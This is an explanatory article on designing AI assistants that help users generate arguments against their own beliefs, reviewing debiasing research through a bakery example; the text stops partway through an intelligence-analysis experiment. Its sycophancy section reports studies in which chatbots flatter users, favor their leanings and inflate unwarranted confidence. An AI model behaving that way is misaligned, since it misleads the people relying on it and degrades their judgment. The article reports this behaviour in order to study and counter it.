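# Training AI assistants to help users argue against their own views

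## What the assistant is being asked to do

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. People often bring them beliefs, opinions or plans they already have. When one of these has a weakness, an assistant can pass over it, point it out, or get the user to find it. Teachers, interviewers and intelligence analysts have long practised getting people to find such weaknesses themselves, and developers can train an assistant to do the same.

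Suppose a user writes that they are leaving their job in March to open a bakery. Their friends love the bread, a shop near the station is available, and their savings will cover a year's rent. The user is sure of the plan and wants help writing it up. One assistant says it's a wonderful idea and starts writing. Another objects that praise from friends doesn't show that strangers will buy the bread, that building work can run months late, and that savings to cover a year's rent won't necessarily cover a year's wages. A third agrees to help but first asks, "If the bakery had closed by next Christmas, what would be the most likely reason?" The user thinks for a minute and answers that they have never baked for more than twenty people in a day.

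That answer is a self-generated counterargument, a reason against the user's view that the user produces. The objections about friends, building work and wages are supplied counterarguments because they come from the assistant, though a book or another person could also supply them. A supplied list can cover things the user has never heard of, while the remark about twenty people draws on a fact that no assistant could have known. People may also give more weight to reasons they thought of themselves. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea through earlier research on persuasion and adds that the advantage shrinks as the arguments get harder to produce.

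### Why people miss the case against themselves

Myside bias is the tendency to find reasons for one's own side more readily than reasons against it, and to judge those reasons more favorably. It is closely related to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks. According to *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, myside bias differs in its emphasis on the person's own stance on an issue.

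*Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019), a report that dates from 1986, measured the bias by counting arguments. Twenty high-school students each listed their thoughts on a public question, either school funding or a nuclear freeze. They used about ten of the fifteen minutes they were given. On average they produced 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 against it. An interviewer then asked them general questions, pressing for more reasons and for reasons on the other side but giving no hints about the issue. The students came up with an average of 4.9 further arguments against their own position, seven times as many as they had started with. When they picked the two strongest arguments against their side, about three in four of their picks came from the questioning.

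So the students knew the opposing reasons, or could work them out, but had stopped looking for them. This is the main reason to think that a person might gain from a push to look. A plain request helps somewhat. When Perkins's team asked another twenty students for reasons on both sides, arguments against their own view rose from 0.8 to 2.0. The interviewer's questions increased them far more, although some of the students who got the plain request may have run short of time.

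Clever or open-minded people don't seem to do this searching unprompted. Among the students Perkins interviewed, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test offered more arguments for their own side at the outset, but no more arguments against it than other students did. In *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task* (2003), 112 undergraduates wrote arguments for and against their own position on three issues. They favored their own side on all three, and cognitive ability made no difference to how strongly they favored it. Scales that measure open-mindedness do not predict this bias either, according to the studies that *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reviews.

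People who are already torn over a decision give more balanced reasons. Perkins also recruited 39 adults who were in the middle of a major decision about work, health or family and had spent an average of 125 hours thinking about it. They gave nearly as many reasons against their preferred choice (4.0) as for it (4.7). On the nuclear freeze, the same adults' reasons were lopsided in favor of their own view. The would-be baker, who is sure, probably has more to gain from being asked for opposing reasons than someone who has been losing sleep over a decision for weeks.

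One established way to get people to look for arguments against their own views is to have them "consider the opposite": think of reasons their judgement might be wrong, or ask how they would judge if the evidence pointed the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this instruction in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. It corrected bias better than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

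Socratic questioning means helping a person examine a view by asking questions, without stating the answer. Each question can respond to what the person has just said, whereas consider-the-opposite is a single instruction that suits any topic. Perkins's interviewer came close to Socratic questioning, but the questions were general.

Intelligence analysts are the main users of structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures for exposing assumptions and testing rival explanations. An analyst might list every assumption behind a forecast and mark the ones that, if false, would invalidate it. Having the steps in writing makes it harder to skip the uncomfortable ones.

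### How an assistant gets its manner

An assistant is built on a language model, which first learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. This gives the model knowledge and fluency but no settled way of treating a user, so it could become any of the three assistants that answered the baker. Developers determine how it treats users through further training, usually by combining several methods.

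One method is imitation. Writers or another model produce example conversations containing the kind of reply the developer wants, and training on them makes the model more likely to produce such replies. A developer who wanted the assistant to ask the question about next Christmas would include many conversations with replies like that, along with others in which the assistant should just help.

In another method, people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model that only predicts which reply people would pick.

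In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes its own replies and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for each one. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward can come from the model that predicts people's preferences, from an automatic check (such as whether a piece of code runs), or from a model that grades the reply against written criteria. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, a reward based on their preferences pushes the assistant towards agreement.

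### Sycophancy and what it does to users

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers measure it in different ways, so rates from different studies can't be compared directly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several: agreement with false statements, endorsement of the user's conduct in a quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user has framed a problem.

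Current models agree with users a great deal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed what users had done or meant to do 49% more often than human respondents did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had ruled that the writer was in the wrong. In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot came away feeling about 25% more in the right than those who used a non-sycophantic one, and about 10% less willing to make amends. Because there was no group without a chatbot, it is unclear how much of that gap came from the sycophantic chatbot and how much from the other one.

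Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, examined how agreement might inflate confidence even in a sensible user. Their 557 participants had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then got a new example from a chatbot, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. A natural guess is narrower ("they go up by two"), and an example like 8-10-12 fits that guess without showing that it is too narrow.

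Let *h* be any possible rule, *h\** the rule the user proposes, and *d* the next example. A sensible user updates by Bayes' rule, so the new belief in *h* is proportional to *p(d|h)* × *p(h)*, the probability of the example if *h* were true times the old belief. If the examples come from the true rule, repeated updating leads to the truth. A sycophantic source instead draws them from *p(d|h\*)*, based on the user's own guess. The user, unaware of this, updates as before and grows more confident in *h\** because every example fits it. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over users and examples, the new belief in each rule equals the old one, so users as a group get no closer to the answer even as individuals grow more confident. This can happen even when every example is true and the user is unbiased.

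The experiment supported this. Among people who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first and last rounds. Among those whose chatbot gave random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 249 experts to predict the outcome of an experiment on everyday advice. In the experiment, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a pool of thirty, ranging from investments to gifts to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes. About 82% of the experts expected the chats to drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

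The chats brought people's choices closer together by 0.22 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the choices spread). They also reduced errors on questions with a correct answer, and people grew more confident. Yet the chatbots were sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations they raised favored the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026, and all of them favored the user's side on average.

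The harm seems to depend on how much contrary material reaches the user, which would explain why these results differ. In the number game, the chatbot controlled all the new evidence and could confirm a wrong guess indefinitely. In the decision experiment, 38% of the points the chatbots raised still went against the user, and the chatbots also stated facts. A more sycophantic version, which raised fewer opposing points, removed most of the convergence, though it did not leave people further apart than no chat did. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports a similar pattern for politics. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse. One-sided facts accounted for the agreeable chatbots' effect.

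Conlon and Schwardmann found that the number of questions a chatbot asked had no relation to how far choices converged. Nobody had instructed those chatbots to ask for counterarguments, so this is weak evidence against asking for them, but it suggests that questions in general have no special effect.

### Calibration and effect size

Confidence rose in both the number game and the decision experiment, but accuracy rose only in the decision experiment. This matters for calibration, the match between how confident a person is and how often that person is right. Someone who is 80% sure of each of ten predictions is well calibrated if eight come true and overconfident if only five do. A single prediction isn't enough to judge calibration, because an 80% forecast should sometimes fail. People who used ordinary GPT-5.1 in the number game became less well calibrated, since they grew surer while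 94 in 100 of them were wrong. People in the decision experiment had at least some reason to feel surer, though their confidence may have risen more than it should have.

Researchers often report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In the number game, confidence rose by 9.5 points among people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses and fell by 20.6 among people whose chatbot was told to contradict them, a difference of 30.1 points. Individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 29 points, so *d* is about 1.04, which is very large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would gain more confidence than a random person from the second about 77% of the time. Effects in experiments on political conversation tend to be smaller. Zhu and colleagues report a *d* of 0.20 for the difference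 in how far two kinds of chatbot dialogue shifted people's opinions. The same comparison then gives 56%, where 50% would mean no difference.

### Three aims

A large *d* for a change of opinion is a success only if the aim was to change opinions. The question about next Christmas could have any of three aims. The first is to change the baker's mind, in which case the question works if the baker drops or revises the plan. The second is to make the baker's confidence fit the evidence, in which case it can work even if the baker becomes surer, provided the evidence supports that. The third is to improve the baker's reasoning, so that the baker weighs more and better reasons on both sides, and ideally does so without help next time.

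Questioning can draw out fuller reasoning without changing many minds, as Perkins's interviews show. It raised the share of arguments against the students' own side from 16% to 45% of the total, but only three of the twenty students changed their position. Of the rest, four became more confident and one became less confident. We can't tell whether the students' confidence fit the evidence any better, since the questions had no agreed answer.

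The gain in reasoning may also have depended partly on the interviewer's presence. Perkins separately tested whether students could reason this way unaided, using a sixteen-lesson course in which 37 students practised finding reasons against their own positions. On a written test taken afterwards without prompting, the number of such reasons rose from 1.2 to 2.3, a much smaller gain than with the interviewer.

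The aims can also conflict. If the baker rents a commercial kitchen for a weekend, bakes two hundred good loaves and goes ahead with more confidence, a developer who counted changed minds would record a failure. The same developer would give a higher score to an assistant that had frightened the baker out of a sound plan. Practice at finding objections is also risky, because a person can find objections to true beliefs too. An assistant that leaves people doubting everything equally has improved neither their calibration nor their discernment, since discernment means lowering confidence in false beliefs more than in true ones.

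## What happens when people argue against themselves without AI

Perkins's interviewer drew out opposing reasons by questioning students one at a time. Most other experiments used a sentence or two of written instructions, which is closer to what an assistant could add to an ordinary conversation. Experiments with large samples found that asking people for reasons against a number they have just heard reduces its influence on their own estimates, and that writing in favor of a policy they oppose makes them slightly less opposed to it. Much of the other evidence, including the evidence for the common advice not to ask for many reasons, comes from experiments with a few dozen students.

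### Reasons against one's own answer

In the death-penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues, participants judged the quality of research on whether executions deter murder. The consider-the-opposite instruction had them ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had favored the other side. Asking participants to be fair helped less, perhaps because people who favor their own side usually think they are already being fair. Lord and colleagues also reduced bias without the instruction, by using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

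The same approach also reduces overconfidence. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, each person picked an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For ten more, they first listed every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated each reason's strength.

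When people didn't write the reasons, they were 72.0% confident on average and right 62.9% of the time, a gap of 9.1 points. After writing them, they were 69.7% confident and right 66.9% of the time, which cut the gap to 2.8 points. The drop in overconfidence probably wasn't due to chance, though the rise in accuracy could have been.

A second experiment, with 200 people, used a lighter version of the task. After choosing an answer, some people wrote the best reason for it, some wrote the best reason against it, and some wrote one of each. Koriat and colleagues scored calibration as the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. If someone is 90% confident in a set of answers and 75% of them are right, the gap is 0.15 and its square is 0.0225. Writing a supporting reason barely changed the score (0.020 to 0.018), presumably because people think of those reasons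 anyway. Writing a contradicting reason improved it from 0.015 to 0.009.

Koriat and colleagues concluded that only contradicting reasons help. Their figures make this less clear, because the people who wrote one reason of each kind improved by the same amount, from 0.012 to 0.006, though that improvement could have been due to chance. This group also gave weaker reasons against their answers. Many only qualified the supporting reason, much as the baker might write "my friends love the bread, though they are my friends." Asking only for the reason against seems safer, but the evidence for this is weak.

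People found it surprisingly hard to argue against their own answers. Of the 66 asked to write reasons against them, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favor. An interviewer or an assistant can notice this and ask again, unlike a printed booklet.

In the first experiment, people's confidence closely followed the strength of the first reason they listed for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match), but had no relation to the strength of their reasons against it. Looking for objections seems to have made people less confident in general, without making them weigh good objections more heavily than bad ones. Lower confidence improves calibration for people who are overconfident, as most of these volunteers were, but it could make a cautious person's calibration worse. It did not harm discernment here, since confidence still separated right answers from wrong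 ones as well as before.

Considering a plausible alternative can help even if it isn't the exact opposite. In 1995 Edward Hirt and Keith Markman had people explain how an event might turn out a certain way, which by itself tends to make that outcome seem likelier. Some participants then explained another outcome as well. In all three experiments this made their judgments less lopsided, even when the second outcome wasn't the opposite of the first, provided that they found it plausible. So instead of imagining bankruptcy, the baker could explain how the bakery might survive but leave them without a free weekend for five years. That could also make them less sure it will turn out as they hope.

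### Reasons against a number

When people estimate a quantity, their answers drift towards any number they have recently considered. Psychologists call this anchoring. Paying people for accuracy or warning them about the effect does little to prevent it. An assistant will encounter it often, because users bring prices, deadlines and forecasts that somebody else suggested.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested a remedy on 60 German car mechanics and dealers who didn't know they were in an experiment. A man brought in a ten-year-old Opel with a dent and asked whether it was worth fixing. He told some of the experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told the others about 5,000. Half of the experts then gave their own estimate. Before the other half gave theirs, the man told them that a friend considered his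 figure too high (or too low) and asked, "What would you say argues against this price?"

Among experts who gave no reasons, those who heard the high figure valued the car at an average of 3,563 marks, and those who heard the low one at 2,520. Among experts who gave reasons, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783. That gap is two thirds smaller, although each average came from only 15 people.

Twenty years later, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Designing to Debias*, recruiting 1,221 British public managers and employees online. Participants decided how many days staff should have to answer a citizen's email, and scored an employee's performance out of 100. Each scenario contained a low or a high number. About half of the participants also had to give two reasons why that number was too low or too high.

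| Estimate | Gap between high and low anchor, no reasons | Gap after giving reasons | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the car | 1,043 marks | 347 marks | 67% |
| Days to answer an email | 20.0 days | 13.8 days | 31% |
| Performance score | 18.6 points | 9.8 points | 47% |

Each person saw a randomly chosen number, so a smaller gap means that the number had less influence. Giving reasons reduced the influence of both the high and the low anchor in both scenarios (*d* = 0.23 to 0.76) but never eliminated it. When the scenario suggested a long deadline, employees shortened it after giving reasons but managers didn't, though Nagtegaal and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison and advise caution about it.

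A person asked to explain why a number is too high also learns that somebody thinks it is, so in both experiments some of the change may have come from that hint rather than from the reasons. Among the car experts who heard the high price, those who gave more arguments against it tended to give lower estimates, which suggests that the arguments caused some of the change.

Mussweiler and colleagues ran another experiment that separates the effect of listing reasons from the correction of bias. They asked 31 students to estimate the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and the chance that an opposition politician would become a candidate. Before each estimate, the students compared the chance with 20% or 80%, supposedly picked at random. Some listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three why it wouldn't, and some listed none. Reasons for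 the event raised the estimates by about half a standard deviation, and reasons against it lowered them by about as much, whichever number the students had seen first.

Listing reasons moves a judgment toward the side those reasons support, which corrects the judgment only if it was off in the other direction. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can distort an estimate that was already accurate.

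According to earlier research that Nagtegaal and colleagues cite, naming the direction ("why might this be too low?") works better than asking for reasons in general, but it is also more leading. If the baker has budgeted three weeks for building work, an assistant has good grounds for asking why that might be too short, because building work overruns far more often than it finishes early. If nobody knows which way a figure is likely to be wrong, an open question such as "what could make this figure wrong?" is less likely to push the user off a good estimate.

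### How many reasons to ask for

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that listing two reasons worked better than listing ten. They were studying hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that a known outcome was likely all along. Students read a paragraph about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some also learned who had won, and had to list either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won.

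In the larger of two experiments, 79 students estimated how likely they would have considered the actual result if they hadn't known it. The estimates averaged 48% among students who never learned the result and 58% among those who learned it but listed no thoughts, a difference that reflects ordinary hindsight bias. The average was 54% after students listed two thoughts and 68% after they tried to list ten. An experiment with 56 other students had a similar result. Those who had to find ten ways for the losing side to win gave it a much lower chance of winning than those who had to find two.

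Sanna and colleagues explain this by how hard the task feels. Most students couldn't come up with ten thoughts, and those who tried rated the task as much harder. They seem to have inferred from this difficulty that there were few alternatives, and that the real outcome must therefore have been nearly inevitable. In a follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed four or twelve ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Listing twelve backfired again, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

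Advice to ask for about two reasons often rests on these experiments, but they don't show that two reasons help. With only about twenty students in each group, the average of 54% was not reliably different from either 58% or 48%. The experiments are better evidence that asking for ten reasons does harm, although that finding has also become doubtful.

The doubts concern the ease-of-retrieval effect, the broader theory that people judge by how easily examples come to mind as well as by what the examples are. In the original 1991 study, people asked to recall twelve times they had been assertive rated themselves less assertive than people asked to recall six. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) later gathered results from 142 papers on the effect. But journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, and *Why Are Ease of Retrieval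 Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021) argues that this bias alone could account for 200 significant results in that literature.

Direct tests have not supported the theory. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer, 2021) repeated the 1991 study with 661 people and didn't find the effect. The researchers also asked 343 people for different numbers of reasons to justify picking somebody from a lineup, and the number didn't affect their confidence. In most of these studies the longer task did feel harder, but people didn't draw the conclusion that the theory predicts. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm) had a similar result with 392 people, whose feelings of ease changed while their likes and dislikes did not.

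Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) reports that a journal withdrew another of Sanna's papers, on feelings of ease in judgments about the past, because its data were invalid. That notice doesn't concern the 2002 experiments, and neither Groncki nor Ingendahl repeated them. The backfire therefore remains possible, but a developer shouldn't treat it as established.

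Some results even favor longer lists. Koriat's volunteers improved most when they wrote every reason they could find, about three per question across both answers, and Perkins's interviewer drew out nearly five new objections per student. Neither study set a target that people were bound to miss. Finding four reasons is a success when the request was for "any you can think of" but a failure when it was for ten.

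A sensible rule is to ask for one reason, or two at most, and let the user add more. One contradicting reason was enough to improve calibration in Koriat's experiment, and two were enough to weaken anchoring in the British survey. Nagtegaal and colleagues chose two after testing three on six people, who generally found the first two easy and slowed down at the third. If the backfire turns out not to exist, asking for so few does little harm, since the assistant can ask whether anything else comes to mind.

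When people run out of counterarguments, how much they can conclude from that depends on how well they know the subject. The car experts found an average of 2.7 arguments against the high price but only 1.3 against the low price, which was much closer to what they thought the car was worth. Their difficulty was a sign that the low price was reasonable. Students who have read one paragraph about a war in Nepal learn nothing about the war from running out of ideas. An assistant could tell a first-time baker that they are closer to the students than to the car experts.

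### Averaging two of one's own estimates

In 2009 Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig proposed a simple procedure for revising a numerical estimate. A person makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, thinks of reasons why it might be, makes a second estimate in light of those reasons, and averages the two. Psychologists call the general idea the "crowd within," because averaging many people's guesses cancels out some of their errors, and a person who thinks again from a different angle can get a little of the same benefit alone.

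Suppose fitting out the bakery will cost $32,000, but the baker first estimates $20,000. The baker then assumes this estimate is wrong, remembers that ovens need ventilation, and says $40,000. The average of the two estimates is $30,000, which reduces the error from $12,000 to $2,000. Averaging works so well here because one estimate was too low and the other too high.

Suppose the baker instead decides the first estimate was too high, because second-hand ovens are cheap, and says $16,000. Averaging the two estimates gives $18,000, which increases the error from $12,000 to $14,000.

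More generally, let *e₁* be the error of the first estimate and *e₂* the error of the second, with estimates that are too low counted as negative. The average has an error of (*e₁* + *e₂*)/2, which is smaller in size than *e₁* whenever *e₂* lies between *e₁* and −3*e₁*. If the first error is −$12,000, the second can lie anywhere between −$12,000 and +$36,000, so any second estimate between $20,000 and $68,000 makes the average better than the first guess. The second estimate has to move in the right direction, but it can overshoot the true value by up to three times the first error before averaging does harm.

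The average can be less accurate than one of the two estimates. If the baker's second estimate had been $28,000, the average would be $24,000, which is better than the first guess but worse than the second. The baker can't know which estimate is closer, so averaging protects against relying on the worse one.

Herzog and Hertwig had people guess the dates of historical events twice. Averaging the two guesses made people about 4% more accurate than their first guesses when they had assumed those guesses were wrong before guessing again, and hardly more accurate when they had simply guessed again. A much bigger 2018 study by Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem used 1.2 million entries from guessing competitions with prizes. Averaging several guesses by the same person improved accuracy, especially when time had passed between them, but averaging many guesses by one person was barely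 better than averaging two guesses by different people. The contestants weren't told to doubt their earlier guesses, so the study supports averaging in general but can't show how much the doubting adds.

The procedure suits costs, dates and probabilities. It doesn't apply to a choice such as whether to open the bakery, although the baker could average two estimates of the chance that the bakery survives a year.

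### Writing for the other side

Counter-attitudinal advocacy requires a person to build a case for a position they don't hold, rather than give just a reason or two. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, mostly by having students write essays in favor of something unpopular.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test so far. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people, nearly all for an essay on raising tuition fees at their own university. Two groups had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs containing only arguments in favor of the increase, supposedly for a university committee. Experimenters reminded one of these groups that they were free to refuse and told the other to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, proposed other topics for the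 committee to consider.

Students who had freely agreed to argue for the increase ended at 2.60 on a scale from 1 (strongly against it) to 9 (strongly in favor), while students who had proposed other topics ended at 2.14. The effect was *d* = 0.26, which by the conversion used earlier means that a random student from the first group would be more favorable than a random student from the second about 57% of the time. Most of the students still firmly opposed the increase.

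Most participants had also stated their opinion at least a week beforehand. Those who freely argued for the increase had since moved 1.00 point towards it, but those who wrote about other topics had also moved 0.47 points (*d* = 0.31 for the difference). A before-and-after comparison without this neutral group would have made the essay's effect look about twice as large.

People who were not reminded that they could refuse ended at 2.66, almost exactly where the others did. The theory of cognitive dissonance holds that acting against one's beliefs is uncomfortable and that people relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. Someone following orders can blame the orders, so the theory in its usual form predicts more change among people who feel they had a choice, and dozens of earlier experiments had reported that pattern.

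Critics objected that the people without a reminder still felt fairly free, rating their freedom at 4.4 out of 9, and so might have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that in nine earlier studies, people in the same kind of group had reported feeling even freer, and those studies had still counted as support for the theory. They also reviewed 104 earlier experiments, which averaged about 17 people per group. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology takes about 86 per group. None of the experiments had a plan published in advance, a step that stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the result they want.

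It is unclear why the essay worked at all. Vaidis and colleagues favor a version of dissonance that depends on inconsistency but not on choice. They point out that people who argued for the fee increase felt more conflicted while writing than people who wrote about other topics. Yet among those who freely argued for it, the people who felt most conflicted ended up least favorable to it, and differences in discomfort did not explain the essay's effect. A simpler explanation is self-persuasion, in which people thought of arguments for higher fees and found some of them decent. The experiment can't rule out either account. Students also gave their opinions immediately after writing, so some may just have wanted to seem consistent. The results give developers no reason to make users uncomfortable on purpose.

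The direction of the change matters more for an assistant than its cause. Opinions moved towards the side the experimenters chose, though nothing in the exercise tested whether higher fees were a good idea. If the baker had to write a page on why they should keep their job, they might well come to favour keeping it, but this would be weak evidence that keeping it was right. Writing an essay for the other side is better suited to changing people's minds than to improving their calibration.

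Classroom debates apply the same exercise to spoken argument. In 1999 Thomas Budesheim and Arlene Lundquist studied debates in psychology courses, where some students defended the side they already favored and others defended the side they opposed. Students who argued for their own side tended to keep their views, while those who argued for the other side shifted more often. The result fits the essay experiments and suggests that a debate in which students choose their own sides may only harden their opinions. The study was small, though, and because debaters also hear their opponents' arguments, it can't show how much of the shift came from the students' own.

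### Explaining how a policy works

A gentler approach doesn't mention the other side. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain, step by step, how policies they had opinions on would produce their effects. People often think they understand how a policy works until they try to explain it. Afterward, participants rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their position didn't have the same effect. The finding became popular because it offered a way to soften opinions without arguing.

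The finding that explaining a policy makes people's positions on it less extreme has not held up well. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three replications with about a thousand people, all with plans published in advance. Participants again admitted to understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. Asking the baker to describe an ordinary Tuesday from the first loaf to closing time may therefore reveal that they haven't worked out who will serve customers while they bake, but it may not make them any less set on opening in March.

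## Structured analytic techniques an assistant could run

A question such as "Why might the bakery have closed by Christmas?" leaves the user to decide how hard to look for an answer. Intelligence agencies wanted something more thorough, and Richards Heuer of the CIA and others introduced structured analytic techniques. These were optional until a 2004 law, passed after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken judgments about Iraqi weapons, made them compulsory in American intelligence work. Britain brought in similar reforms. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that agencies adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible, and made little effort to test them.

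An assistant could remove much of the tedium of structured analytic techniques by keeping the lists, doing the arithmetic and noticing skipped steps. Whether that is worth doing depends on the technique.

### The key assumptions check

The user first writes the view in one sentence, and the assistant pushes them to make it specific enough that it could turn out to be false. For example, "I'm opening a bakery" becomes "a bakery near the station will pay me a living wage within a year." The user then lists everything that must be true for this to happen. People tend to leave out what they take for granted, so the assistant can add missing assumptions from earlier in the conversation, such as that the building work will finish before March.

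Next, the user says why they believe each assumption and what could make it false. The assistant records the answers and asks again when a reason only restates the assumption. Finally, the user marks the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were false and decides which to check first. The assistant can suggest cheap ways to check them. For example, spending a weekend baking in a rented kitchen and selling the bread at a stall would test whether one person can bake enough and whether strangers will pay for it.

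There is little direct evidence for this check. RAND, an American research institute, complained that the intelligence agencies had made little effort to find out whether any particular technique improves analysis. In a preliminary review of a small sample of intelligence reports, RAND found that those using structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. But analysts may use these techniques when a question already seems open, and a report that covers more outcomes doesn't necessarily predict the right one.

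### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's best-known technique is meant to find out which of several explanations is true. It came partly out of his work on Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector. The CIA had suspected Nosenko of being a plant, and Heuer thought it hadn't considered other explanations carefully enough.

The shop near the station used to be a café, and the baker assumes it closed because the owner was tired of early mornings. The technique starts with a list of every possible explanation, and the assistant can add any the baker has missed. Suppose they settle on three: the café had too few customers, the rent was too high, or the owner wanted to stop working.

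The baker then lists the evidence, while the assistant asks for facts that bear on the explanations the baker doesn't favor. The assistant draws a table with the explanations in columns and the evidence in rows. The baker rates how well each fact fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (highly consistent). The assistant has the baker finish each row before starting the next, so that the baker considers every fact against all three explanations.

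| Evidence | Too few customers | Rent too high | Owner wanted to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The café closed on the day its lease ended | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It had shortened its opening hours that year | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The landlord had just lowered the rent | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| The owner opened another café across town a month later | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| The coffee kiosk opposite has a queue every morning | −1 | 0 | 0 |
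| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−1** | **−2** | **−2** |

Before adding anything up, the baker removes evidence that doesn't help to separate the explanations, such as the end of the lease, which fits all three equally well. Under Bayes' rule, this evidence doesn't change the baker's beliefs. If the baker starts with a belief of 1/3 in each explanation, and the café had a 60% chance of closing on that day under any of them, multiplying the two gives 0.2 for each. Dividing by the sum, 0.6, gives 1/3 again.

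The assistant then totals the negative ratings and ignores the positive ones. It ranks the explanation with the lowest negative total as the most likely. Here that explanation is that the café had too few customers, which is also the one that should worry the baker most.

Two steps remain before the baker can settle on a conclusion. One is to check how much the result depends on a single rating. If the baker had rated the queue at the kiosk −2 instead of −1, all three explanations would have tied, and the technique doesn't define the boundary between those ratings. The other is to list further observations that would support or undermine the result, which the baker could look for here by calling the former owner.

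The counting rule also discards information. The shorter opening hours fit every explanation, so they add nothing to the totals, and the baker might well delete them. But suppose a café with too few customers would cut its hours 90% of the time, and a café closing for either of the other reasons would do so 30% of the time. If the three explanations start out equally likely, the shorter hours raise the probability of too few customers from 33% to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)). Evidence is uninformative only when it is equally probable under every explanation, and a column of positive ratings doesn't show whether it is.

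Mandel and colleagues give a starker example. One hypothesis strongly fits four facts and strongly conflicts with a fifth, but only conflicts count, so it scores −2. Another is almost unrelated to the facts but conflicts mildly with one, so it scores −1 and ranks higher. They suspect that this scoring rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but one conflicting fact seldom refutes an explanation of why a café closed.

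### Whether competing hypotheses improves judgment

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) and a paper by Mandel and colleagues report different measurements from the same experiment, so they count as one test. Fifty British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months in the job, took part during a training course. Half had just had a half-day session on the analysis of competing hypotheses and had to use it. The other half had no such training and could work however they liked.

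The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke and whether he had a job. They also knew what share of each tribe had each characteristic. By Bayes' rule, he most likely belonged to the Conda tribe (46%), with the Dengo next (31%).

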